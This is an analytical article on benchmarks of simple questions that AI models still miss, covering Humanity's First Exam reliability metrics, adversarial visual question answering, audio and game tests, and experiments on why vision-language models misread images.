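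The researchers found 321 seeds between May and June 2026. Judging how scarce easy stumpers had become would also require knowing how many candidates all five models answered correctly every time. The final exam has 136 families, each with a seed and three variations, so fewer than half of the seeds became families. Three of the 23 skills have no families. Following strict or negative instructions has 13, commonsense and physical reasoning, where the car-wash question would probably belong, has four, and basic arithmetic has three. These counts may reflect where errors were easiest to find, or only which questions the researchers chose to keep.

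Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variations change a seed's wording, objects or layout but keep its logic. Rojas reports that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image and 228 are text only. Google DeepMind has published 112 of the prompts and keeps the rest private so that developers can't train on them.

### Right once or right every time

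If a model has the same chance $p$ of answering a prompt correctly on every try, and its tries are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

With $p$ at 97%, the chance that at least one of four tries is right (pass@4) is above 99.999%. The chance that all four are right is $0.97^4$, or about 89%, and it falls with every extra try, while the chance of at least one right answer rises.

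The family versions apply the same idea to four related prompts. A family counts towards family pass^4 only if the model answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries, which takes 16 right answers. Family pass@4 is more lenient, and Faisal describes it as solving a family at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two the Family Reliability Gap.

Google DeepMind collected six answers to each prompt, without web search or code. A standard way to estimate pass^4 from six answers is to calculate the fraction of possible sets of four that contain no wrong answers. If one of the six is wrong, 5 of the 15 possible sets avoid it, so a single error lowers the estimate for that prompt from 1 to one third.

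Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, got 97.8% of prompts right on a single try. GPT-6.2 Sol got 97.3% and Gemini 4 Neon 96.8%. On family pass^4, Astra scored 92.4%, Gemini 4 Carbon 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 73.7% and the weakest model 18.6%. With 136 families, sampling error alone could move a score like Astra's four or five points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

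These scores are higher than independent errors would allow. If Astra had a 97.8% chance on every answer, it would get all 16 right in only about 70% of families:

$$0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$$

Astra got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of the families. Its wrong answers, 2.2% of the total, all fell in the other 7.6%, where it got about 29% of answers wrong, or between four and five out of 16. If the errors had been scattered at random, each failed family would have had only slightly more than one on average. The errors were instead concentrated in a few families that exposed a recurring weakness.

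Astra might miss one of the four prompts every time, which would account for four errors out of 16. The top five models' perfect family pass@4 scores would rule this out if a model has to solve each prompt at least once, but not if one right answer anywhere in the family is enough. Even the weakest models scored close to 99% on family pass@4, which suggests the more lenient rule.

The choice of questions may also have affected the ranking. Of the five models used to select the seeds, two came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If newer models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, the exam contains fewer questions aimed at the weaknesses of OpenAI's models, which took the top two places in single-try accuracy. Bowman and Dahl raised this kind of objection to adversarial tests.

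Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) states that frontier models made "significant progress" on the exam over the previous six months, but gives no figures. Some of the apparent progress could come from how the researchers selected the questions. If a seed got in because of one unlucky error in 20 tries, even the same models will usually score higher on it the next time. The 96% to 98% scores are also probably lower than the leading models would get on a random selection of equally simple questions, because models had already missed every seed at least once.

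### Where the errors are

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects in another 23%. Only 58% of the prompts include an image, so those prompts led to a wrong answer roughly twice as often as the rest.

One published prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. A model has to separate the words, find the third letter in each and match it to a colour, and a mistake at any step makes the whole answer wrong. Another prompt asks how many coffee mugs in the forefront of a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but this depends on which mugs count as being in the forefront, so a different answer could come from the wording as well as from poor vision.

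Kelly and colleagues report that more reasoning time helped models much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This would make sense if the model misreads the picture, because further reasoning then builds on that mistake. In the car-wash question, everything the model needs is in the text or is common knowledge, and Jo's instructions to state the goal first were often enough to correct the answer.

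### The human comparison

People also made mistakes on this exam. Faisal reports that at least three of four independent raters answered every seed in the final set correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. That average means that about 37% of the seeds, or roughly 50 of the 136, had one wrong answer among the four.

The leading models were therefore more accurate than the raters on a single try, by about seven points in Astra's case. The selection favoured people, since it kept only questions that most raters got right and at least one model missed. The comparison is rough, because the human figure covers only the seeds while the models' scores include the variations. More careful raters might also have done better. But these results don't support the claim that ordinary people outperform the best models on these questions.

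People may still be more consistent than models. A person who counts the mugs correctly will probably give the same answer when asked again, whereas a model may not. The 90.8% figure comes from single attempts, so it doesn't measure consistency. To compare people with models on pass^4, researchers would need to give the same people the same questions and variations repeatedly, ideally far enough apart that they don't remember their answers.

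### Does an occasional miss count?

If a model answers a question correctly 97 times out of 100, whether the question has stumped it depends partly on what people use the model for. Someone who asks a single question and can check the answer loses little from a rare mistake. A program that carries out a long task without supervision may fail if any step goes wrong. If each step has an independent 97% chance of success, the chance of completing the task falls below half after 23 steps. For this kind of use, pass^k is a better guide than pass@k, though many real systems can detect and correct some errors.

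An occasional miss is weaker evidence than consistent failure that a model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem on most tries can evidently solve it under some conditions. Stanford HAI reports a related warning from Angelina Wang, an information scientist at Cornell, that benchmarks measure specific tasks well but not the underlying traits and abilities. Calling a wrong answer to the car-wash question a lack of "common sense" assumes that the same weakness will appear in other situations, which researchers would have to test.

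The car-wash results also show that repeating a question in exactly the same form isn't enough to tell whether a model can answer it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the question right every time with one short prompt and wrong every time with a longer one, so testing only one of these prompts would have been misleading. Testing a family of questions that vary in wording and setting can separate a lasting weakness from a reaction to one prompt.

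People who write questions to fool models could report how many tries out of, say, 20 the model got wrong, both on the original question and on its variations. One error in 20 would then count as unreliability, while 18 in 20 across several wordings would be strong evidence that the question stumps the model. Humanity's First Exam accepts both kinds of question as seeds, so we can't tell from its number of seeds how many easy questions models still get wrong most of the time.

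The exam's public contest runs until 15 December 2026. If the organisers publish the unsuccessful submissions as well as the winners, and test each successful one repeatedly, they could estimate how many attempts it takes to find an easy question that a leading model usually misses.

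## Questions built on images, sound and interactive games

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. People had started writing picture questions to fool models five years earlier, in 2021, when two groups separately built adversarial sets for visual question answering, the task of answering a question about a photograph. Models were then close to human accuracy on the standard test, VQA v2. The workers who wrote that test's questions had tried to think of ones a smart robot probably couldn't answer, but they had no model to test them on.

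### Photographs that defeated the best model of 2020

In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) had Mechanical Turk workers write questions to fool MoViE+MCAN, the winner of the 2020 VQA competition. Workers saw a photograph of an everyday scene, typed a question and judged whether the model's answer was wrong. They could enlarge details of the picture, and they could skip it after three failed attempts. Other workers then checked that the model was wrong and that the question needed the picture, which ruled out questions such as "What is the capital of USA?". Ten more people answered each question that passed.

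Three models correctly answered an ordinary question about whether a cat in a photograph looked happy, but all three miscounted the cartoon drawings on its tie. There were four drawings, and the models answered one, one and two. Another question was about the brand of a television, which was an LG. One model answered Sony and two answered Samsung.

The workers wrote 75,669 questions and claimed that 43.7% of them fooled the model. The checkers confirmed errors on 37.7% of all the questions. Only about one claim in seven failed the check, compared with about half in Adversarial NLI, perhaps because people can judge an answer about a photograph more easily than a subtle inference. Sheng and colleagues also report an average of 5.25 tries and just under four minutes for each confirmed error. But 75,669 questions for 28,522 confirmed errors is only about 2.7 per error, so they must have counted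 tries in some other way.

To score an answer, they compared it with those of the ten people. If $n$ of the ten gave the same answer, it earned

$$\min\left(\frac{n}{3},\,1\right),$$

so an answer that three people gave counted as fully correct. The table shows average scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | VQA v2 | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8 | 91.2 |
| MoViE+MCAN, the model in the loop | 73.6 | 10.3 |
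| The same design, trained again | 71.4 | 26.6 |
| VisualBERT | 70.4 | 28.7 |
| M4C, which can read text in a picture | 67.7 | 33.5 |
| BERT, which saw only the question | 39.5 | 26.9 |
| Most common answer for each type of question | – | 27.4 |

The model in the loop had been wrong on every question, yet it scored 10.3 instead of zero. It scored about 0.1 on questions where all ten people agreed, so nearly all its credit came from questions on which people disagreed. Since matching one person's answer earns a third of the credit for a question, between a tenth and a third of the questions had at least one person who gave the same answer as the model. Some of these people were probably careless, and some of the questions probably had more than one defensible answer.

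Eight of the twelve other models that used both the picture and the question scored below a rule that always answers "no" to yes/no questions and "2" to questions about numbers (the last row of the table). This comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because the rule was given the type of answer each question needed and used the most common answers in the adversarial set, while the models had learned their answers from ordinary questions. Two models gained four to five points after further training on a small part of the adversarial set.

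M4C scored highest on the adversarial questions, although it did worse than most of its rivals on VQA v2. It could read signs and labels, which many of the adversarial questions required. The questions were therefore hard partly because other models lacked a skill that later developers could add.

### Three rounds in which the writers kept winning

The other group, Li, Lei and colleagues (2021), modelled the dynamic data collection for *Adversarial VQA* on Adversarial NLI. They ran three rounds and retrained the models between them. For each question, they picked one of three models at random. Writers had five tries per picture, and nine other people then answered each question that seemed to have fooled the model. The pictures came from the web in the first two rounds, and the third round added film stills and users' uploads.

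| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fooling rate | 48.9% | 56.1% | 50.7% |
| Verified fooling rate | 35.2% | 49.0% | 34.4% |
| Average tries per picture | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Seconds per verified error | 71 | 54 | 57 |
| Questions that involve counting | 23.3% | 30.0% | 35.3% |
| Questions about relations between things | 8.3% | 27.7% | 28.3% |

The verified rate rose here between the first two rounds, whereas in Adversarial NLI it more than halved, though the researchers there had also switched to a better network. Li and colleagues suspect that the writers learned the models' weaknesses faster than the models learned from the writers. The last two rows, based on hand-labelled samples of 300 questions per round, support this. The writers asked more and more counting questions, and the later ones often involved small or half-hidden objects. The fall in round 3 is harder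 to interpret because the pictures changed as well. Many of the film stills showed people, as did the photographs the models had originally trained on.

Retraining raised the smaller UNITER model's score on the test questions from 18.8 to 24.1. On round 3, the retrained model scored 23.3, while a version that never saw the pictures scored 22.8. On VQA v2, the scores with and without the pictures were 72.7 and 46.2. The model had apparently learned which answers tend to go with which questions, such as that the answer to a counting question is often not two, but had learned very little about the pictures.

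Li and colleagues also compared their writers with programs that reword existing questions. TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms, needed about 40 tries per question and fooled the model 1.4% of the time. A second program succeeded with 11.6% of questions. A third reached 88.6%, but it worked only on questions of more than ten words, which were about one in twenty. The programs also caused errors that the writers mostly avoided. Some altered questions no longer had the same answer, so a changed response from the model could be correct.

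### What became of the picture questions

The adversarial picture questions stayed hard for longer than VQA v2 did. *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) tested PaliGemma, a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text), on 10,000 of the questions that Sheng and colleagues had collected. After training on VQA v2, PaliGemma scored 86.3 on that dataset's validation questions, slightly more than the 84.7 that people had scored on part of the set. On the adversarial questions, where people had scored 91.2, it scored 49.8, or 51.0 with a training method that limits how much the model changes.

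Before this training, PaliGemma scored only 30.5 on the adversarial questions and only 54.4 on VQA v2. Part of the later gain probably came from learning to give the short answers that the scoring requires. The model has three billion parameters, which is small for 2025, and the largest models of 2026 might do much better. Still, the comparison shows that a model can match people on the ordinary test and be about 40 points behind them on adversarial questions about the same kind of photograph.

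Test makers have also looked for hard picture questions without having anyone write against a model. *NaturalBench* (2024) pairs two pictures with two questions, chosen so that each question has a different answer for each picture. A model passes the group only if it gets all four answers right, which guessing achieves one time in 16. People passed 92.1% of the groups. Llama 3.2 Vision, with a 70-billion-parameter language model, answered 77.0% of the individual questions correctly but passed only 29.1% of the groups. If its errors had been unrelated, it would have passed about 35%:

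$$0.770^4 \approx 0.35$$

The shortfall would be expected if a model sometimes gives the same answer whichever picture it sees, because one of the two answers is then always wrong. People passed 92.1%, slightly more than the figure of about 90% expected if their errors were unrelated. Scoring single questions would have hidden most of this difference, much as single attempts hid how unreliable models were on Humanity's First Exam.

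Other picture questions are hard because their subjects are rare. In WorldVQA, models must name what a picture shows, including obscure objects, species and cultural artefacts. Gemini 3 Pro got 47.4% right, Claude Opus 4.5 36.8% and GPT-5.2 28%, according to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*. Naming a rare beetle takes knowledge of the species as well as a clear view of it, so WorldVQA has more in common with the hummingbird question in Humanity's Last Exam than with the question about the cat's tie.

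### Quizbowl with pictures

The 2026 QANTA competition tried to combine human expertise with questions that require looking at images. Writers embedded photographs, artworks, maps and diagrams among the text clues of quizbowl questions. They could test computer systems on each draft and earned $5 for each accepted question, according to QANTA (2026). This testing makes the project a form of adversarial data collection, although writers could also submit slides without using the testing interface.

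QANTA's *What's a Pyramidal Adversarial Question* advises writers to crop, redraw or otherwise change famous photographs, because a model may have seen them many times with their captions. It also advises writing questions that need both the picture and the text, since a model may ignore one if the other is enough. Its example of a weak question asks what religion the American politician George Romney belonged to and adds a recognisable photograph of him. The photograph is unnecessary because the text names him. A better question shows him at a march and gives clues that lead to the answer only once the player has worked out which march it was.

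This is difficult to combine with the quizbowl format. In its 2026 instructions, QANTA also asks that the text before a picture be solvable without it, so that a skilled player can interrupt early. A system with enough knowledge could then answer before any picture appears, and the question would test only its reading. The timing also slightly favours people, who see a picture while the moderator reads the accompanying text, whereas computers receive it only after that text is finished. QANTA's *Rules Overview* (2026) describes this as an allowance for human reaction time.

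The published results don't show how well models handled the pictures, because TRAILS, one of the institutes behind the competition, includes questions with images in each system's overall score without reporting them separately. The winning system's score of 0.402 has two parts. The first is the 0.238 points it averaged per interruptible question, where a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 0.5. Answers counted only if they came before a recorded human answer. The other 0.164 measures how much the system's advice improved a partner's accuracy on the bonus questions. The leaderboard's explanation, which still carries the 2025 heading, describes this partner as another language model, GPT-4o mini.

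The winners built their system from two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it. According to *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning*, the system drew up possible answers from the text and used the picture only to confirm or reject them. This should have been a poor strategy if the question writers had followed their instructions closely. The system won anyway, either because the text was often enough or because the other systems were no better at using pictures. Separate scores with and without the pictures would show which explanation is right.

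The system, which used an older model, answered 89.1% of the individual parts of bonus questions correctly. Deciding when to interrupt was harder. The system was supposed to interrupt only when it estimated at least a 90% chance of being right, but only 72.5% of its interruptions were right. In a small trial beforehand, the same threshold had produced no errors. GPT-4o and GPT-4 had shown the same overconfidence in the 2024 matches.

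The winners define their system's reported "win rate" of 71.1% as the share of questions on which they outscored the average participant. The leaderboard defines it differently, roughly as the share of questions that a system answers correctly before its human opponents. The figure doesn't fit that definition, because a system that did this on 71.1% of questions would average at least 0.57 points per question even if it got all the others wrong, far above this system's 0.238. The competition therefore gives no usable estimate of the gap between people and models on these questions.

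### Songs, voices and noises

Boyd-Graber, who runs QANTA, also took part in *AUDITA* (Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues, 2026), a listening test with 9,690 questions about recordings that average 37 seconds. People wrote 6,460 questions for human audiences or to accompany clips made for human quizzes. The other 3,230 come from two older audio test sets and serve as a comparison. Nobody used a model's answers to guide the question writing, so AUDITA is a hard human quiz also given to models, not an adversarial set.

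The largest source was a pub quiz website, with clips sorted into categories such as national anthems or songs played backwards. The site had no written questions, so the researchers added them, such as "What country is this national anthem from?" Other questions came from music quizbowl tournaments, whose clips get easier to recognise as they go on. The researchers split these into separate questions. They also made a multiple-choice version of the test, in which the wrong options resemble the right one. If the answer is a singer, the alternatives are real singers of the same gender, genre and era.

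They recruited people from trivia communities and tested 18 models on the same task.

| | Written answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| People, average | 32.1% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.0% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 14.9% | 34.9% |
| All 18 models, average | 8.9% | 15.7% |

Kabir and colleagues emphasise people's lead over the average model, but most of the 18 models are small open ones, some from 2023 and 2024. People lead Gemini 2.5 Pro by 15 points on written answers and 21 on multiple choice. Even that lead may overstate people's advantage, because the researchers sorted the questions into categories partly so that people could answer those that suited their expertise, while the models had to answer everything. People made only 1,517 guesses, so they can't have attempted more than about a sixth of the questions.

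The models' multiple-choice average has a different problem. They averaged 15.7%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. The researchers say the models were drawn to plausible wrong options. But when the models got the question and options without the recording, they scored 1.3%. Nobody had chosen the wrong options to match these models' errors, so a model that picked any option should have been right far more often. Many of the models probably refused to answer without a recording, or answered in a form the scoring program didn't accept. If they did the same on some questions with the recording, the test understates how well they can hear.

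Music was the models' clearest weakness. When asked to name a song, artist or composer, people got 39.4% of written answers right and models got 5.4%. On questions about the elements of a musical work, people got 41.6% right and models got 8.7%. Models also struggled with environmental sounds, getting 14.9% right on multiple choice. The human score there is uncertain because the paper gives it as 86.7% in one place and 35.7% in another.

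A wrong answer about a song can mean that the model misheard it or that it has never encountered it. To separate the two, Kabir and colleagues also gave the models an automatic transcript in place of the sound. Accuracy on written answers fell from 8.9% to 4.3%, so the sound itself helped. However, one model identified Joni Mitchell as the writer of "River" from the transcript but not from the recording. For a piece by Carl Orff, only the recording worked, because the transcript contained nothing useful.

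The researchers attribute 78% of the errors to missing knowledge and 22% to poor hearing or poor use of what the model heard. This makes AUDITA weak evidence that models can't listen. Most of the gap may exist because people in quiz communities have heard more of this music, and a phone app that matches recordings against a database could answer many of the questions. The researchers excluded such tools to measure the models alone. They tested no model from 2026.

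### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games rather than questions about a picture or recording. The player has to discover the rules and how to win. It falls outside adversarial data collection, which produces questions with answer keys, but it shows unusually clearly how long a gap between people and models can last. People can solve all of its games. The best frontier model at its release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

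Four months later, on 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, as the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The same page also gives a second score of 99.9% for that model on that day.

The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. It shows the model what is happening, passes on its moves and controls what the model can still see of its earlier turns. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which treats models from every company alike. The foundation's Provider Adapter harness let Astra use features that OpenAI designed for managing a long record of events. Better handling of that record would plausibly help, because a player learning the rules by trial and error needs to remember what happened.

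The foundation rightly treats the lower score as the one to use for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but the higher score matters more for deciding whether the games still stump Astra. It could win almost all of them once it had a suitable way of keeping track, so the 37 points it lost on the Standard harness don't show that it couldn't work out the rules. However, the model and OpenAI's software produced the higher score together, just as several models and the program that combined them produced the best result in the second round of First Proof.

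### How quickly the gaps closed

Only two of these tests have scores far enough apart in time to measure progress. One way to compare them is to ask what share of the original gap between people and models has disappeared:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{s_{\text{later}} - s_{\text{first}}}{h - s_{\text{first}}}$$

Here $h$ is the human score and $s$ is the best model score at each date. On the adversarial photographs, the best model score rose from 33.5 in 2021 to 51.0 in 2025, while people scored 91.2, so models closed 30% of the gap in about four years. On ARC-AGI-3, they closed 63% of the gap in a little over five months with the Standard harness, and nearly all of it with the other harness.

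Much of that contrast reflects who worked on each test. Companies test their newest and largest models on ARC-AGI-3 and publicise the results, while the 2025 score on the photographs comes from a small model in a university study of training methods. The years also differ, and models improved much faster in 2026 than in 2022. The contrast therefore doesn't show that photographs are harder for models than unfamiliar games. A frontier model of 2026 might close most of the remaining gap on the photographs the first time anyone tested it.

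The starting score is also misleadingly low when it comes from the model that people wrote the questions to fool. MoViE+MCAN scored 10.3 on the questions that had fooled it, while a different copy with the same design scored 26.6. Measuring progress from 10.3 would count 16 points of improvement that never happened, so the calculation above starts from the best model that wasn't used in writing the questions. AUDITA and ARC-AGI-3 don't need that correction. But on AUDITA, even people who enjoy trivia miss two-thirds of the questions when they have to write an answer, so a model could outscore them and still get most of the test wrong.

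## Experiments on why models miss image questions

If a model answers "four" when asked how many legs a dog has in a picture that shows five, it may have failed to detect the extra leg, or it may have detected all five and given the usual number anyway. Test scores don't distinguish between these errors. Since 2024, several groups have run experiments to tell them apart, mostly with pictures in which they could change one detail at a time.

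### How a picture reaches the language model

*A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes a popular design for vision-language models, which has three parts.

1. The encoder. This network divides the picture into small squares and converts each one into a list of numbers.
2. The translation block. This smaller network converts those lists into the form in which the language model represents words.
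3. The language model. It processes the converted lists together with the words of the question and produces an answer.

Developers usually train the language model on text first, then connect it to the encoder and train the combination on questions about pictures.

Information can be lost at every step. The system may represent the picture too coarsely. In 2024, for example, GPT-4o's low-resolution mode used only 85 tokens for a picture, while its high-resolution mode added 170 for each tile of 512 by 512 pixels. The encoder may not record a narrow gap between two shapes, and it typically processes the picture without using the question, so it can't focus on the part the question is about. The translation block may lose some of what the encoder recorded. The language model may receive the right information but answer from what is usually true, or from a caption.

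### Crowded shapes and letters

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, tested perception with questions about simple drawings that require almost no knowledge of the world. Their test, BlindTest, has seven tasks, including counting how often two lines cross, deciding whether two circles touch, and naming the one letter in a word that has a red circle around it. Four leading models of the time averaged 58%, against 24% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 78%, and GPT-4o scored 50%. The researchers expected people to score 100%.

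Spacing greatly affected accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted overlapping circles correctly 66% of the time, but 100% once the researchers moved them apart. On the circled-letter task, models could read the whole word but, when wrong, often named a letter next to the circled one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 95% accuracy on this task when there were three spaces between letters. These results suggest that models understood the tasks but had trouble with fine spatial detail. Enlarging the picture made little difference on most tasks, but enlarging doesn't change the spacing relative to the size of the shapes.

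All four models counted five interlocking circles correctly at least 83% of the time, but with six circles, the accuracy of every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost to zero. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a group of more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.7% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the Olympic logo, which has five rings. World knowledge can therefore cause errors even in a test designed to exclude it.

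The newest models in the study did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73%, and a version that reasons at length before answering scored 72%. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) still uses BlindTest as a test set, but a limited search found no scores for the leading models of 2026. The drawings are easy to generate, so developers could have trained newer models on similar ones.

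### Familiar objects with one detail changed

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested how expectations affect models' answers. The researchers used image editors and programs to change one detail of a familiar object, such as adding a leg to a dog, a stripe to the Adidas logo or a row to a chessboard. People reviewed the pictures and removed unclear ones. The researchers then asked the models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

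Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all answered every question about the unaltered objects correctly. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17%, and 76% of their answers would have been correct for the unaltered object. They did worst on animals, at 2%. People who had limited time to look scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark, and could count animal legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

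The models also made these errors consistently. Over five runs of the test, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 18% accuracy and got only 27% of the questions right at least once. The table shows how other changes affected the average for all five models.

| Change | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 17.1% |
| The object's name printed above the picture | 12.6% |
| An instruction to rely only on what is visible | 18.9% |
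| A request to double-check the answer | 19.8% |
| The background removed | 38.1% |

Printing the name probably strengthened the expectation of an ordinary object, and removing the background weakened it. Without the background, the share of answers that matched the ordinary object fell from 76% to 35%. But for photographs of animals, removing the background meant cropping the picture to the legs. This hid most of the animal and left fewer details to process, so weaker expectation doesn't explain all of the improvement.

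The perfect scores on unaltered objects show that models recognise the objects, but not that they can count the parts, because a model can answer "four" for an ordinary dog without counting its legs. A better control would use unfamiliar objects with the same number of similar parts. The researchers came close to this with grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern. Accuracy was 22%, and 56% of the wrong answers fitted the surrounding pattern. The models could not have memorised these grids, so a model's expectations can also come from the rest of the picture.

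Optical illusions give similar results. Models correctly answered 78% of questions about the original illusions, but only 24% after the researchers altered the drawings to reverse the right answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception and did better on the altered versions. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) also found that many models keep the same answer when an illusion changes. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) reports another group's replication of the counting results.

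Vo and colleagues state in their main text that showing models examples of altered animals doesn't help, but they report in an appendix that such examples raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 16 to 51 points. The gain for o4-mini was only 2 to 8 points, and its responses sometimes suggested that the examples might be labelled incorrectly. GPT-4.1 may have started to count, or it may have learned from the examples that the usual number was wrong.

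### New questions about the same pictures

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, kept the pictures the same and changed the questions. They took 540 pictures and their original questions from 21 benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each picture. It wrote three of them from the original question or from smaller questions about details, and the fourth from the picture alone.

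All eleven models did worst on the questions written from the picture alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74% on the original questions to 36%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 65% to 32%, and the small open model Phi-4 Multimodal from 50% to 10%. The open Qwen3.5 models had the two highest scores on these questions, 42% and 38%, although the researchers describe open models as falling furthest, to between 10% and 16%.

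The researchers then withheld the pictures from six of the open models. Accuracy on the original questions fell from 40–69% to 5–9%, and it was just as low on the new questions. Few of the models' right answers can therefore have come from the wording alone. But this test can't detect the kind of error that Vo and colleagues found. A model that needs the picture to recognise a dog may still answer "four" without counting the legs.

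The drop between questions also doesn't show that the models had been guessing on the original ones. A new question about the same picture may be harder because it concerns a smaller detail or requires more steps. Claude rated the original questions 2.5 out of 5 for difficulty on average, and those written from the picture alone 4.1. The answer keys may also contain errors. Human reviewers corrected 43% of the answers to the hardest questions, compared with 12% to 22% for the other new ones. The researchers used the corrected answers for scoring, but with so many errors, some probably remain. The errors also suggest that Gemini misread many of the pictures when it wrote the questions.

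### Comparing the encoder with the full model

To find out where the information goes missing, researchers can keep the encoder fixed and train a very simple classifier on the numbers it produces. If the classifier can correctly predict whether two circles touch, the encoder must have recorded something that distinguishes the two cases. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues did this for two BlindTest tasks, and Vo and colleagues did it for legs and plain rectangles. The table compares the classifiers with the complete models.

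| Model and task | Classifier on the encoder's output | Full model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, whether two circles touch or overlap | 99.8% | 73.2% | 50% |
| Phi-3.5, how often two lines cross | 99.5% | 33.1% | 33% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, whether two circles touch or overlap | 100% | 83.6% | 50% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, how often two lines cross | 100% | 37.8% | 33% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, four or five rectangles | 99.4% | 65.5% | 50% |
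| LLaVA-OneVision, four or five legs | 95.3% | 49.7% | 50% |

Both groups conclude that the encoder records the necessary detail and the language model fails to use it. The information about legs remains available through most of the language model. A classifier trained on its last layer got 89% right, while the full model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals.

The rectangle results complicate Vo and colleagues' favoured explanation that the language model's prior knowledge overrides the picture. The task involves no familiar object, and a classifier on the last layer got every answer right, yet the full model got about a third wrong. Prior knowledge probably makes the failure worse, since the full model did worse on animals, but the model also fails to use visual information when no obvious prior knowledge conflicts with it.

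The comparison favours the classifier, which learned from thousands of labelled pictures made for one question, while the full model had to answer without that training. The classifier's success shows that the information is present, but not that a language model could easily find it among everything else the encoder records. In the legs task, the classifier may have detected traces of editing instead of the extra leg, because an image generator made the five-legged animals by editing pictures of ordinary ones.

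Both studies used small models for these tests. The language part of the LLaVA-OneVision model has only half a billion parameters. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that a version with the same type of encoder and a 72-billion-parameter language part was much better at naming circled letters. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the visual information in three models and found that the language part could largely make up for it. A capable language model can therefore do some of the visual processing itself. Even so, *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that, on tasks such as judging art style and visual similarity, language models contain visual information that their answers don't reflect.

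### Captions and passages that change the answer

Pictures often come with text, which can also lead a model away from what the picture shows. *Moground* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an irrelevant caption makes a model abandon a correct answer. One question asks for the colour of a flag in a painting. The flag is pink, and the caption describes the abduction of Helen of Troy without mentioning the flag.

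Another model answered each question with only the picture, only the caption, and both. The researchers kept a picture question only if this model was right with the picture and with both, but wrong with only the caption. They discarded about three-quarters of all the candidates, including some whose answers were in the text. When two people checked a sample of 250, about 97% met the intended condition.

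The researchers tested seven open models and counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the picture alone. Adding the caption made 3.4% to 13.6% of those answers wrong. Unrelated or scrambled text of the same length did less harm, so the caption's content mattered as well as its length. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the filter removed every question on which the caption had misled the checking model. But captions also corrected some wrong answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than these rates.

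In a harder set of questions, the researchers also added irrelevant pictures to reading tasks. Of the seven models, two were more easily distracted by text, four were more easily distracted by pictures, and one showed no clear difference. Models were usually easier to distract on the type of material they handled less well. This counts against the idea that all vision-language models trust text over pictures.

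Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, studied direct conflict. In one of their 2,765 examples, the picture shows a blue sky and a passage describes it as grey. They blurred the pictures and replaced words in the passages, each to six different degrees, and measured how the preferences of four small open models changed. They describe the result with the formula

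$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0.$$

Here $s$ is the logarithm of the odds that the model favours the passage's answer over the picture's. The evidence from the passage is $e_T$ and the evidence from the picture is $e_V$, which is negative when it favours the picture's answer. The researchers measured $e_T$ and $e_V$ by giving the model one source at a time. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ describe how strongly the model relies on each source when it has both, and $\pi_0$ is its preference when it has neither.

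They estimated the weights from examples with at most one degraded source. When both sources were degraded, the formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models' preferences and 69% in the fourth's. A rule that followed the more confident source did much worse.

The formula can explain why a model follows text even though it gives pictures more weight. In photographs of real-world scenes, the average evidence from the passage was 2.88 times as strong as that from the picture for Qwen3.5-4B. The model gave the passage only 0.675 times as much weight, but this still left the passage with the greater influence:

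$$2.88 \times 0.675 \approx 1.94.$$

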